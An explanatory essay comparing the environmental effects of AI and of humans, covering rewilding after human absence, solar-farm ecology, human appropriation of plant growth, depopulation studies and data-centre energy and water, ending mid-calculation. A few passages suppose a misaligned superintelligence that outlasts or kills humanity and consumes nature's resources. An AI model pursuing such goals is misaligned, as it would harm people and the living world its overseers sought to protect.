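# Would AI Be Better for the Natural Environment Than Humans?

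## What the question compares and what counts as good for nature

Many people suppose that if a catastrophe ended humanity, forests would grow over the cities and nature would recover. This idea is behind much of the interest in whether artificial intelligence (AI) would be better for the natural environment than humans have been. Some people hope that AI would manage land, water and wildlife more wisely than people do, or that nature could at least recover if machines replaced humanity. Others expect AI to be worse for nature, because a capable AI would have its own uses for the land, energy and materials that living things need.

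Nature here means living things, their populations and ecosystems, and the conditions that sustain them, such as liquid water and a tolerable climate. It does not include the laws of physics, which would hold even on a dead planet. The biosphere is all life on Earth and the parts of the planet it occupies.

The journalist Alan Weisman wrote the best-known description of Earth recovering without humans. He told Steve Mirsky in *The World Without Us* (2007), a *Scientific American* podcast, that an editor at *Discover* magazine had asked him in 2003 what would happen if people vanished. She had in mind his article about the abandoned villages around Chernobyl, where hedges had grown up to hide the houses and tree roots were breaking the pavement. In the book that followed, also called *The World Without Us*, Weisman wrote that "nature takes over" on the day after humans disappear.

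In his account of New York, crews pump 13 million gallons of water out of the subway even on a dry day. Without people, the power fails, the pumps stop, and parts of the city flood within 48 hours. The water corrodes the steel columns that hold up the streets, which begin to cave in within a couple of decades. Later the buildings topple and leave clearings, where seeds blow in and lime from the crushed concrete makes the soil less acidic.

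All of this happens because nobody maintains anything. If people disappeared but left behind machines that could repair their own pumps and power lines, the subway would stay dry and trees would not grow in the streets. The overgrown city is a picture of an Earth without people or AI, so it is a poor guide to an Earth that AI has taken over.

### Four cases

Arguments about AI and nature often slide between four situations, which need separate names.

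When AI is a tool, as it is now, the fair comparison is between people with AI and people without it. People set the goals, and AI changes how well or how cheaply they reach them. A park ranger may use it to find poachers, and a mining company may use it to find ore. According to the London School of Economics, in *What direct risks does AI pose to the climate and environment*, AI could support climate action and the protection of biodiversity, but data centres need a great deal of energy and water, and the hardware needs mined critical minerals. The computer scientist David Rolnick told *Scientific American* that policy should cover what people do with AI as well as its emissions and water use. If AI gives a fishing fleet better forecasts, for example, the effect on fish depends on what the fleet's owners want and what the law allows.

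In an AI-run economy, people are still alive, but AI makes most of the decisions about what to build, where to farm and what to mine, and robots do most of the work. People might still write the laws and own the firms, or they might have control only in name. This matters for nature because voters who still have control can close a forest to loggers. We should compare an AI-run economy with a human-run economy at the same date. Comparing it with today's world would mix the effect of AI with the effects of decades of growth and new technology that might have come anyway.

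"AI after people" means that humans are gone and AI remains. Writers who worry about it usually imagine a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work. They also usually assume it is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. Misalignment alone does not determine how such an AI would treat nature. Its makers may have given little thought to wildlife, and an AI with different goals could in principle care about forests more than they did, or not at all.

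The empty Earth has neither people nor AI, so it can serve only as a baseline. A pandemic could produce it, and so could the space aliens that Weisman imagines taking everyone to a zoo. Much of the comfort people take in the thought of nature surviving AI comes from this scenario, even though it involves no AI.

One case can turn into another. A society that uses AI as a tool may hand it more and more decisions until AI runs the economy. An AI that killed everyone and then broke down would leave an empty Earth, though perhaps a badly damaged one.

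### Two kinds of value

A thing has instrumental value if it is useful as a means to something else. For example, a mangrove swamp has instrumental value for a village it shelters from storms.

A thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, regardless of its uses. Someone who thinks the extinction of an unknown deep-sea snail would be a loss, even though nobody would miss it, believes the species has intrinsic value.

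While people are alive, valuing nature for its usefulness to them and valuing it for its own sake often lead to the same actions, since a healthy forest is both useful to people and, on many views, good in itself. Once people are gone, a forest can be valuable only for its use to animals or machines, or for its own sake. Philosophers dispute whether forests have this second, intrinsic kind of value.

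Weisman met both attitudes when he talked about his book. He told Mirsky that about 90 percent of people first said a world without humans sounded nice, and then had a second reaction, that it would be sad not to have humans around. This was his impression from conversations, not a survey result. People liked the idea for nature's sake but were sad about losing humans, and a finding that some future was good for forests would not address that sadness. Weisman did not think that everyone had to disappear for the Earth to return to a healthier state.

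### Ways to measure what is good for nature

Someone who has decided why nature matters still needs a way to tell whether it is doing well. Five measures come up repeatedly:

- Number of species: how many kinds of organism live in a place, or survive in the world. The local and the global count can part company, since a common dove that moves into a desert adds one to the desert's list and nothing to the world's.
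- Mass of wild life: the total weight of wild plants, animals and microbes. Crops and livestock do not count. Field researchers often weigh the plants on a small plot as a stand-in.
- Ecosystem function: how well an ecosystem grows plants, breaks down dead matter, stores carbon and holds water. A system with few species can sometimes score well.
- Freedom from control: how far living things go their own way without a manager. A zoo does badly here however many species it keeps.
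- Welfare of wild animals: how well life goes for the individual animals that can feel. A population can grow while most of its young starve.

Freedom from control is probably the hardest of these to score. Weisman visited a forest of about half a million acres on the border of Poland and Belarus, with a herd of 600 bison. He called it the last fragment of primeval forest in Europe, and it seemed to him more complete than any other he had seen. The forest is still there because a Lithuanian duke made it a game preserve in the 1300s, and Polish kings and Russian tsars later kept it as a private hunting ground. This raises the question of whether a forest is free when it grows unmanaged inside a boundary that people enforce. The same question would arise if an AI guarded the forest.

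### A solar farm on grazing land

The measures can give conflicting results even for a single field. Several teams of ecologists have compared the ground under solar panels on pastures with the ground nearby.

Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Plant and soil responses to ground-mounted solar panels in temperate agricultural systems*, sampled 32 solar farms in England and Wales. They clipped plants and took soil cores under the panels and in the gaps between the rows, and at three farms they also sampled neighbouring pasture. Under the panels, plants covered less of the ground and weighed less than in the pasture. The soil was 15.5% more compact and held 23.6% less particulate organic matter, which is mostly partly decayed plant remains. If pasture plants count as wild, the panels reduced the mass of wild life.

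But the panels covered only about a third of the land on those three farms. When the researchers averaged the soil under the panels and in the gaps, weighted by area, it held slightly more organic carbon than the pasture soil. Someone who cares mainly about carbon storage, an ecosystem function, could call the same farms a small improvement, although three sites are weak evidence.

It is harder to judge whether a solar park is good for nature when soil animals are counted too. Arnaud Lec'hvien and other French researchers studied 20 solar parks in southern France, ten near the Atlantic and ten near the Mediterranean, half of them mown and half grazed. According to pv magazine's *Solar parks reshape soil biodiversity, plant traits* (2026), they found 37.5% fewer species under the panels than in unshaded parts of the same parks, though in grazed parks, plants under the panels grew up to 72%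 taller. The number of springtails, tiny wingless animals that live in soil and leaf litter, fell by about three quarters. Soil respiration, the carbon dioxide that roots and soil organisms give off, fell by around 62% overall, but the grazed Atlantic parks showed no significant change. Lec'hvien told the magazine that mowing did more harm than grazing to the soil food web, while grazing did more harm to pollinators. A site manager choosing between the two therefore cannot do the best for both groups.

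Location can reverse the result. For *Effects of photovoltaic power station construction on terrestrial ecosystems* (2023), researchers in Lanzhou, China, pooled data from 16 papers. They expressed each effect as a log response ratio, the natural logarithm of the value under the panels divided by the value on comparable ground without them:

ln RR = ln(value under panels ÷ value without panels)

A ratio of zero means no difference. For grassland, the ratio was 0.751 for the weight of plants above ground and 1.000 for plant cover, or about 2.1 times the weight and 2.7 times the cover. This is the opposite of what Carvalho and colleagues found in Britain. Several sites the Lanzhou researchers discuss are in dry parts of China, where shade probably protects plants from heat and drought, while plants in British pasture are more likely to lack light. The pooled data showed no significant change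 in the number of plant species on grassland solar farms, despite the extra growth. In woodland, where builders clear the trees before installation, the ratio for the number of plant species was −0.555, a loss of about 43%.

Judging a site by its number of bird species can conflict with judging it by its freedom from human influence. Young, Meliopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of Solar Energy Development On Breeding Birds in Desert Grasslands*, surveyed 100 plots in and around a 214-hectare solar facility in New Mexico, up to 1.6 kilometres from its edge. Distance from the facility had no significant effect on where the songbird community lived, but plots with more grasshoppers and crickets were more likely to have birds. Two species that do well around people, the Eurasian collared dove and the house finch, were found almost only inside the facility, and both increased from one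 year to the next. They would add two species to the site's count, but anyone who valued the grassland for its wildness would see them as a sign that it was becoming more like a suburb.

Researchers who agree on a measure can still disagree about what caused a change in it. Jarčuška and colleagues reported that solar parks in Slovakia can increase bird diversity on farmland. Valera, Šálek and colleagues (2024) replied in *Comment on "Solar parks can enhance bird diversity in agricultural landscape"* that the study's design and analysis could not establish that the parks caused the difference. Developers do not choose sites at random, and a field may have been good for birds before they installed the panels.

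None of these figures measures welfare. The loss of three quarters of the springtails is a great harm if springtails can feel and their lives are worth living. It may be good if those lives are mostly bad, and it makes no difference to welfare if springtails feel nothing. Counting springtails in a soil core does not show which of these is true.

The answer also depends on whether effects beyond the site are counted. The solar farm destroys habitat elsewhere if the farmer's sheep move to newly cleared land, but it helps distant wildlife by slowing climate change if its electricity replaces coal. An AI in command of a whole economy would make land-use choices like this over millions of hectares, and a person or an AI would have to decide which effects to count.

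### The two claims to test

The debate turns on two claims. One is that AI would harm nature less than humans do. The other is that AI, because it is so efficient, would deplete nature faster. They sound like a contradiction, but each can be true of a different case, and part of the reason is simple arithmetic:

total harm = amount produced × harm per unit produced

Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI managers cut the habitat lost per tonne of goods to a tenth. If production stays level, the total loss also falls to a tenth. If production grows a hundredfold, the total loss rises tenfold. An enthusiast who looks at the loss per tonne and a pessimist who looks at the total can therefore both be right.

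If people use AI as a tool, they might hold production within legal limits and use AI to waste less and protect more, which would make the claim of lesser harm true. If AI outlasts people, no human law would limit production, and a superintelligence with large ambitions might use up in decades what humans would have taken centuries to reach. The claim of faster depletion would then be true, but it would not refute the earlier society's success in reducing harm. An AI-run economy could go either way, depending on who sets the limits and whether they hold.

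Even within one case, the answer can depend on the measure. An AI might keep a breeding population of every known species in reserves while building over most of the remaining land. Fewer species would die out than under human management, but far less wildlife would be left. Two answers contradict each other only if they concern the same case, measure and period.

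## How humans harm nature and what happens where they leave

Whether AI would harm nature less than humans do depends partly on how much harm humans do now. Ecologists have measured this harm using the share of the world's plant growth that people take, the total weight of wild animals, and the number of species.

### How much plant growth people take

Almost every land animal lives on plants or on something that ate plants. Net primary production is the plant material that grows in a year, minus what the plants use up to stay alive. Human appropriation of net primary production, or HANPP, is the part of this growth that human land use keeps from other organisms:

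HANPP = harvest + growth lost through land conversion

The harvest includes crops, grazed grass, timber, by-products and losses in the field. The second term is the difference between how much natural vegetation would grow on the land in today's climate and how much vegetation grows there now.

*A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) combines satellite maps with farming and forestry statistics, and uses a vegetation model to estimate how much would grow on the land if nobody used it. For 2020, the estimate was 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon. People harvested 10.3 billion tonnes, and land conversion reduced growth by another 1.4 billion, which together equal about 19% of potential growth. The share was 68% on cropland, 15% on grazing land and 11% in managed forests. Across all land, it was 36% in Europe and 14% in Latin America.

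These figures miss some of the harm from intensive farming. Fertiliser and irrigation make some fields grow more than natural vegetation would, so the second term in the formula can be negative. It is negative for the world's cropland as a whole. A farmer who doubles a harvest with fertiliser may therefore take no larger share of potential growth, even if the run-off and pesticides kill wildlife. The figures also depend on the model used to estimate potential growth. Most models put it at around 60 billion tonnes of carbon in 2000, but one put it at 78 billion.

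Land that people farm, graze, log or build on accounts for about 76% of potential plant growth on land, according to figures from Matej and colleagues. The remaining 24% is wilderness, which in this dataset includes some land that people use occasionally and very lightly. People who argue that AI would crowd out nature sometimes say that nearly 90% of plant growth on land is already under direct human influence, and a looser definition of influence could bring the total closer to that figure.

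But people can influence land while taking little of what grows there. A herder whose goats cross a hillside once a year influences all the plants on it but takes very few of them. Even on the land that people use, they take only about a quarter of potential plant growth. Across all land, about four-fifths of potential growth is still available to other organisms. Because so much is left to take, an AI economy could be far worse for life on land than the human economy has been.

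### Wild and domestic mammals

A second measure compares the weight of wild mammals with the weight of humans and their animals. The best-known figures came from Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo in 2018. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) replaced them with a 2023 estimate from Milo's group, which gave similar results. Humans make up 36% of the total weight, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals, including whales, 5%. Farmed pigs weigh about as much as all marine mammals.

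Nearly 8 billion people at an average of 50 kilograms weigh about 400 million tonnes. The figure for wild mammals is much less certain, because researchers had population reports for only about 6% of land mammal species and used a statistical model for the rest. But that 6% makes up most of the weight, and Our World in Data expects the wild share to stay well below 10% under other assumptions.

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domestic mammals together, and that humans and domestic mammals now weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes. Wild mammals are down to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, where Greenspoon works.

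Much of the damage on land happened long before industry. Ritchie (2021) writes that more than 178 species of large mammals died out in the Quaternary megafauna extinction, which accompanied the spread of humans across the continents. The total weight of wild land mammals has fallen by about 85% over the last 100,000 years, but the starting point for that figure is uncertain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* notes that the earlier researchers warned how hard it was to estimate, and that media reports largely ignored the warning.

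The total weight of all mammals, wild and domestic, has nearly tripled since the 1850s because farmers used fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and more productive crops to feed more people and livestock. None of the gain was in wild mammals, though someone who cared only about the amount of animal life might still call it an improvement.

### Species lost from the world and from a place

Extinction figures look less dramatic than those for weight. According to *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, scientists have recorded just under 700 vertebrate species as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over the last 520 years. Many small invertebrates have probably vanished unnoticed. The review also classes 40% of plant species as endangered. In its 2019 global assessment, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), the main international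 body that reviews this research for governments, estimated that about a million animal and plant species were at risk of extinction.

The background extinction rate is 0.1 to 1 per million species per year, and *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* puts the recent rate at 100 to 1,000 times that. But a species can lose most of its members without dying out. Greenspoon and colleagues found that the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, while only about 2% of their species have gone extinct.

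Researchers have argued for years about whether individual places are losing species. Two large reviews of sites monitored over time found no general decline in species numbers, according to *Environmental Characteristics and Anthropogenic Impact Jointly Modify Aquatic Macrophyte Species Diversity*. Newly arrived species, such as the collared doves in New Mexico, can keep the number of species at a site steady while the global number falls.

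For *The global human impact on biodiversity* (2025), Keck, Peller and colleagues gathered 2,133 studies that compared places under human pressure with similar places that were not, covering 97,783 sites. For 1,139 of the comparisons, they could calculate the same log ratio that the Lanzhou researchers used for solar farms. The average for the number of species was −0.181 (95% confidence interval −0.291 to −0.071), which means the affected sites had about 17% fewer species, and plausibly between 7% and 25% fewer. *A meta-analysis of declines in local species richness from human disturbances* (Murphy and Romanuk, 2013) had found a similar decline, 18.3%, in a much smaller set of studies.

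The mix of species also changed under every kind of human pressure. Keck and colleagues found that affected sites tended to become more alike over large areas and less alike over small ones. They did not find the general increase in similarity, or "homogenization", that many ecologists had expected.

These results come from places where researchers looked for human damage, so 17% is not an estimate for the average patch of land. More than 95% of the studies also lacked measurements from before the damage, so the comparison will be off if people tend to farm places that already had fewer or more species. Reviews that follow sites over time have a different weakness, because many of their sites had lost species before anyone started counting. A forest that became a field in 1900 will show no loss in counts made after 1980.

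### Causes and planetary boundaries

Ecologists usually sort the causes into five groups. IPBES ranked them by their effect on nature worldwide since 1970, from largest to smallest: changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation such as fishing and logging, climate change, pollution, and invasive species. In Keck and colleagues' data, pollution and habitat change had the strongest effects. They caution that a ranking depends heavily on the context and the measure, and that pollution experiments may use unusually high doses.

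The planetary boundaries framework gives a broader measure. It sets safe limits for nine processes that keep the Earth stable enough for people to thrive, such as the climate and the flow of fresh water. *Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar and Rockström, 2026) reports that humanity has crossed seven of the nine limits. According to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, four of the seven are in the high-risk zone: climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows, and synthetic chemicals and other new substances. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are past their limits but at lower risk. Airborne particles and the ozone layer are still within their limits.

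The boundary for biosphere integrity has two indicators, the extinction rate and the share of plant growth that humans take, and both are in the high-risk zone. These measures overlap with the evidence above, so they should not count as a separate finding. The baseline is the stable climate of the last 11,700 years, when people developed farming. Earth could leave that range and still have plenty of life, though the change would harm many present species.

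### What would disappear with people

A simple identity separates the reasons why total impact is high:

impact = population × consumption per person × impact per unit of consumption

Suppose a million people live on an island, each eats 20 kilograms of beef a year, and a kilogram of beef takes 100 square metres of pasture. The island then needs 1,000,000 × 20 × 100 = 2 billion square metres of pasture, or 2,000 square kilometres. If half the people leave, it needs 1,000 square kilometres. If those who stay then eat twice as much beef, it needs 2,000 again.

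Multiplying the first two factors gives the amount produced, so this is the earlier formula for total harm with one term split in two. It is true by definition and does not show how one factor responds when another changes. When the islanders leave, the owners may replant the pasture with trees or sell it for a car park. *A systematic review of biodiversity and demographic change* found that most studies link population change to harm, but a considerable number found benefits or effects that depended on context. Very few looked at shrinking populations.

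If everyone died and no AI remained, the first factor, population, would be zero and all new consumption would stop. If machines survived, their impact would be the number of machines times the resources each one used times the impact per unit of resources.

The largest human demand that AIs would not inherit is the demand for food. Cropland and grazing land account for about 80% of the plant growth that people take, based on figures from Matej and colleagues. This is a good reason to expect some relief for nature if AIs replaced people. An AI-run economy with billions of people still alive would bring no such relief, because it would have to feed them and supply the machines as well.

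The other pressures would be easier for machines to keep up:

| Pressure | If people vanish and no AI remains | What an AI economy might continue |
|---|---|---|
| Land-use change | Farming, grazing and logging stop | Mines, roads, factories and power plants |
| Direct exploitation | Hunting and fishing stop | Harvests of any living material that machines can use |
| Climate change | Emissions from human activity stop, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | Emissions from any fossil fuels it burns |
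| Pollution | New production stops, though untended tanks and pipes leak | Waste from mining and manufacturing |
| Invasive species | Ships stop carrying new ones, but established ones stay | Freight that carries seeds and insects |

People have built on only about 1.6 million of the world's 132 million square kilometres of land. Human history therefore gives little guidance on what happens when the main demand for land is for factories and power instead of food.

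### Chernobyl and Japan

Places that people have left partly test whether nature recovers without people. The most famous is the exclusion zone around Chernobyl, which the Soviet authorities evacuated after the nuclear accident of 1986. Tatiana Deryabina and colleagues surveyed large mammals in the Belarusian part of the zone for *Long-term census data reveal abundant wildlife populations at Chernobyl* (2015). Elk, deer and wild boar were about as common as in uncontaminated nature reserves in the region, and wolves were more than seven times as common. One plausible reading is that farming, forestry and hunting had limited these animals' numbers more than the radiation did.

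The biologists Anders Møller and Timothy Mousseau, however, have reported fewer birds, insects and mammals in the more radioactive parts of the zone. Both findings can be true because a large area can gain wildlife even if animals do badly in its most contaminated spots. But researchers still disagree about how healthy the animals are, and large mammals are only a partial guide to how other species there are doing.

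Japan is losing people slowly, whereas Chernobyl emptied almost all at once, and the results for nature in Japan are much less encouraging. *Biodiversity change under human depopulation in Japan* (Uchida, Matanle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 158 sites where rice fields, ponds, woods and villages lie close together. Observers had counted birds, butterflies, fireflies, frog egg masses and plants for 5 to 17 years, starting in 2004. The study compared these counts with the number of people living in the surrounding 100 square kilometres. Between 1995 and 2020, that number fell at 64 sites, rose at 43 and showed no clear trend at 51.

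Uchida and colleagues found that every group of species they studied, except non-native plants, declined where the human population was falling. Most groups declined faster there than elsewhere. The study therefore found no "depopulation dividend", the recovery of wildlife that many people had hoped for as humans become fewer. Where the human population was growing, birds declined while butterflies and native plants increased. Wildlife was most stable where the human population was also stable.

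One reason is that the land did not go back to nature. None of the 64 sites with shrinking populations lost urban land, and 17 gained some. Farmland shrank at 31 sites, but forest grew at only ten. Owners often sell disused land for roads, shopping centres or car parks, or bigger farms take it over and work it more intensively. Japan had more than 9 million empty homes in 2023, and few owners pay to demolish them.

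Many of these species also depend on traditional farming. Frogs, fireflies and meadow plants live in habitats that farmers create by flooding paddies, cutting grass and coppicing woods. When the farmers stop, the paddies dry out and tall weeds such as goldenrod take over. For these species, the last factor in the impact identity is negative, because each extra bag of traditionally grown rice helps them.

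Whether depopulation seems to help or harm wildlife depends partly on which species are studied. Katayama (2024), in *Effects of human depopulation and warming climate on bird populations in Japan*, found that forest specialists had increased moderately, while open-country birds had declined, and had done so faster where there was more abandoned farmland. Someone who wants Japan's forests back could see this as the start of a recovery. Uchida and colleagues left out undisturbed forests and mammals, their sites still had people living nearby, and 17 years is a short time for a field to become mature woodland. Their study is good evidence that a gradual human retreat can harm the wildlife of farmed landscapes, but it is little guide to what the same land would look like after a century without people.

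Wildlife can also recover where people stay but stop killing it. Marine mammal populations have increased moderately in recent decades, after an international moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986.

### Land that people have shaped for thousands of years

Japan's rice landscapes began to form about 3,000 years ago, so their wildlife has had a long time to adjust to farmers. Long histories of human use are common. In *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* (2021), Erle Ellis and colleagues used reconstructions of past populations and land use to estimate that people already inhabited nearly three-quarters of the Earth's land 12,000 years ago, including most of the woodlands now thought of as wild. In regions that now look natural, the number of vertebrate species correlated more closely with past land use than with present land use.

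Ellis and colleagues argue that the current crisis comes mostly from people taking over land that earlier societies had lived on without ruining, and using it more intensively. On this view, the harm to nature depends on how people use the land and how much they take from it, rather than on whether they are present.

This argument calls for caution for two reasons. People may have settled in places that were already rich in species, because those places had more food and water, and then the match between old settlements and present wildlife would not show that people helped. The argument also leaves out earlier extinctions. Many of the largest mammals had died out by 12,000 years ago, so the species that lived alongside people afterwards had already survived the first encounter.

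Still, many habitats that conservationists value now depend on management. *Holistic understanding of contemporary ecosystems requires integration of data* notes that grazing by domestic animals often maintains semi-natural habitats. If people vanished, a flower-rich pasture would turn into scrub and then, in many climates, forest, which would benefit forest birds at the expense of meadow butterflies. To preserve the butterflies, an AI would have to keep grazing or mowing the land.

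## What AI does to the environment now

As long as people use AI as a tool, its own consumption of electricity, water and materials is the easiest part of its effect on nature to estimate.

### Electricity and carbon

Most worldwide figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, according to NS Energy's report on the IEA's findings. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the figure for 2025 at 485 TWh, up 17%, and projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA's 2025 projection for 2030 was 945 TWh, slightly more than Japan uses. Its newest outlook gives 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data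 Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

Data centres also store photographs, process payments and run websites, so only part of this electricity goes to AI. The IEA found that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025 and expects it to triple by 2030. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the newest outlook, puts AI's part of the increase at 350 TWh a year. If tripling adds 350 TWh, AI-focused centres used about 175 TWh in 2025, a little over a third of the total. This is a rough inference from projections, and nobody has measured the share directly.

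Even the totals for past years are estimates. The industry publishes little, so the IEA works from shipments of AI servers and satellite images of 93 large AI sites, according to TRT Haber. Capacity figures are easier to find but can overstate electricity use. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* puts the capacity of the world's data centres at about 120 gigawatts. Running at full power all year, they would use about 1,050 TWh, roughly twice the IEA's estimate for 2025.

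Estimates for single tasks vary far more. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) used Microsoft Copilot to read scientific papers. With no official data found on Copilot's energy use, the study assumed 0.05 watt-hours (Wh) per token, which is a word or piece of a word. At that rate, two prompts about three papers used 1,000 Wh. *MADP* (2026), which describes a system for processing invoices, assumed 0.5 Wh per query, or 1 Wh per invoice, since each invoice needs two queries. Reading three papers takes more computing than processing an invoice, but probably not a thousand times more.

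Data centres' carbon emissions depend on how power companies generate the electricity. Carbon Brief, using IEA data, estimated that data centres produce about 0.5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, rising to 1% by 2030, or 1.4% if they grow faster. The IEA projected that these emissions would double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035. In the newest outlook, they rise by 70% as early as 2030, according to TRT Haber. By then, American data centres would get about 60% of their electricity from gas and Chinese AI data centres about half from coal, while those in the European Union would get about 70% from renewables. In August 2026, American companies had plans for about 180 gigawatts of new gas power linked to data centres, nearly as much as all the gas plants in the European Union. They may drop many of these plans, since the IEA does not expect every data-centre project to go ahead.

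Energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But making videos, reasoning at length and running agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. Total energy use has therefore kept rising, perhaps partly because of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes AI cheaper to use and so raises demand.

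### Water, land, mining and discarded hardware

A data centre evaporates water to cool its computers, and the power stations that supply it evaporate more. In *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) estimated the water Llama-3-70B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, needs to write a 500-word page. They calculated that cooling evaporates about 9 millilitres and electricity generation about 61, then doubled the total to 140 millilitres to allow for manufacturing. An estimate that counted only the cooling water would be less than a tenth of that.

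Differences like this may explain some of the wide range in published figures. glia.ca (2026), a personal compilation, lists 0.3 to 45 millilitres of water per chatbot query, citing Google and Mistral, a French AI company. The Dutch academic Alex de Vries-Gao estimates that the whole AI industry used more water in 2025 than global demand for bottled water and emitted as much carbon dioxide as New York City, according to the press report *AI boom has caused same CO2 emissions in 2025 as New York*.

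The world total for data centres' water use is a poor measure of the harm to wildlife, because the harm depends on where and when the water is taken. Fish need enough water in their own river during a dry month, and a litre taken in a dry valley does more damage than one taken beside a large lake. Data centres are also clustered, with nearly half of American capacity in five regions, according to the IEA.

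Land use has been the largest cause of harm to nature since 1970, but data centres have needed little land so far. If a solar farm in a sunny place produces 0.1 TWh a year per square kilometre, supplying all 950 TWh in 2030 would take 9,500 square kilometres, about 0.6% of the land people have already built on. The data centre buildings take up much less. The harm from the solar farms would depend on the site, as with other solar farms.

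Mining and hardware waste are harder to estimate. *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* models a company training an AI on 512 chips for 24 days. The electricity accounts for 25.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the manufacture of the chips for 1.0 tonne, assuming each chip lasts three years. If the owners replaced the chips after 18 months, the manufacturing figure would double, and so would the number of chips they threw away. Ren and colleagues say that manufacturing can account for about 10–30% of a server's footprint, and that reliable data are often lacking. *A view of the sustainable computing landscape* points out that chips designed specially for AI save electricity but raise emissions from manufacturing.

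Carbon figures leave out most of what mining does to wildlife. A copper mine in a rainforest and one in a bare desert could emit the same amount of carbon per tonne of copper, but the first would destroy far more habitat. Much of the waste from AI servers is also still to come, because most of them are probably still running. The world's stock has grown 18-fold since 2020, according to Asianet Newsable.

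### A page written by a person and by AI

Some researchers argue that AI does less damage than the human work it replaces. In the best-known comparison, *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (2024), Tomlinson, Black and colleagues found that AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) per page of text than a human writer, and 310 to 2,900 times less per picture than a human illustrator. CO2e converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

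Their figures for ChatGPT and an American writer show where these ratios come from. Their estimate for ChatGPT assumes 10 million queries a day and a complete retraining every month:

- Training: 552 tonnes ÷ 300 million queries = 1.84 grams per query
- Running the model: 3.82 tonnes a day ÷ 10 million queries = 0.38 grams per query
- Total: about 2.2 grams

They took the running figure from an informal online estimate. For the writer, they started with the average emissions of someone living in the United States:

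- Emissions per hour: 15 tonnes a year ÷ 8,760 hours = 1.7 kilograms
- Time per page: 250 words ÷ 300 words an hour = 0.83 hours, or 50 minutes
- Emissions per page: 1.7 × 0.83 = about 1.4 kilograms

Dividing 1,400 grams by 2.2 gives about 640. The published ratio for ChatGPT is 1,100, so Tomlinson and colleagues apparently used a lower figure for a page than for a query. This doesn't affect the argument much, because the comparison depends mainly on the 15 tonnes.

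Those 15 tonnes include the writer's car, heating, food and holidays, spread evenly over every hour of the year. But the writer does not disappear for 50 minutes when AI writes the page. They may rest, go shopping or write something else, and most of the 1,400 grams goes into the air anyway. The computer is different, because the writer can switch it off. Tomlinson and colleagues estimate that a laptop causes 27 grams of emissions in that time. The change in the world's emissions therefore depends on what the writer does instead:

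| What the writer does while AI writes the page | Change in emissions |
|---|---|
| Stops consuming anything at all | 2.2 − 1,400 = about −1,398 grams |
| Switches off the laptop and rests | 2.2 − 27 = about −25 grams |
| Uses the laptop for other work | +2.2 grams |

Only the first row gives a saving close to the headline result. The saving in the second row is small, and it disappears if the writer asks ChatGPT for 12 or 13 drafts before choosing one. If the writer goes for a drive, emissions could rise by much more than 2.2 grams.

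The industrial ecologist Stefan Pauliuk made a similar criticism in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*. LCA, or life cycle assessment, is the standard method for adding up a product's effects from raw materials to waste. Pauliuk said the study's largest flaw was scaling down a person's yearly footprint, which includes holidays and home heating that have nothing to do with writing a page. He would count the office space the writer uses and allow for the many AI drafts that people throw away. He did not dispute the direction of the result, and expected AI to do much better per unit of text.

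Ren and colleagues, who include Tomlinson, defended counting a worker's wider footprint as part of the task's. They argue that an employer in effect rents part of a person's life, typically 40 hours a week. The salary pays for a whole way of living, not just the calories burned by typing, and they think environmental accounts should work the same way. Their own comparison was more cautious and counted only the writer's emissions from electricity generation. It found that a 500-word page produced 800 grams of emissions when written by an American and 15 grams when written by Llama-3-70B. The human writer used 44 times as much energy as the model in the United States, but only 3.4 times as much in India.

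The rent argument does not show how emissions would change if an employer switched to AI, though it may be a fair way to divide responsibility for emissions that are already happening. A writer who is dismissed still eats and heats a home, perhaps with money from another job. The difference between the two countries shows the same problem. The AI does the same work in both comparisons, but it looks much greener beside an American than beside an Indian because Americans consume more.

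Comparing AI's footprint with people's whole footprint makes sense only if AI has replaced the people themselves and their consumption has stopped. The comparison is little help in judging what happens when AI takes over their tasks, because people keep consuming.

### Invoices and computer programs

A narrower comparison can still favour AI. *MADP* charges an office worker with 3.5 kilograms of CO2e a day, for commuting, office heating and cooling, and equipment. An employer can save some of this by doing without the worker. For AI, the same study assumes that cooling and other overheads add half to the 0.5 Wh per query, and that each kilowatt-hour emits 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide. For 100,000 invoices, this gives:

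200,000 queries × 0.5 Wh × 1.5 = 150 kilowatt-hours

150 kilowatt-hours × 0.3 = 45 kilograms of carbon dioxide

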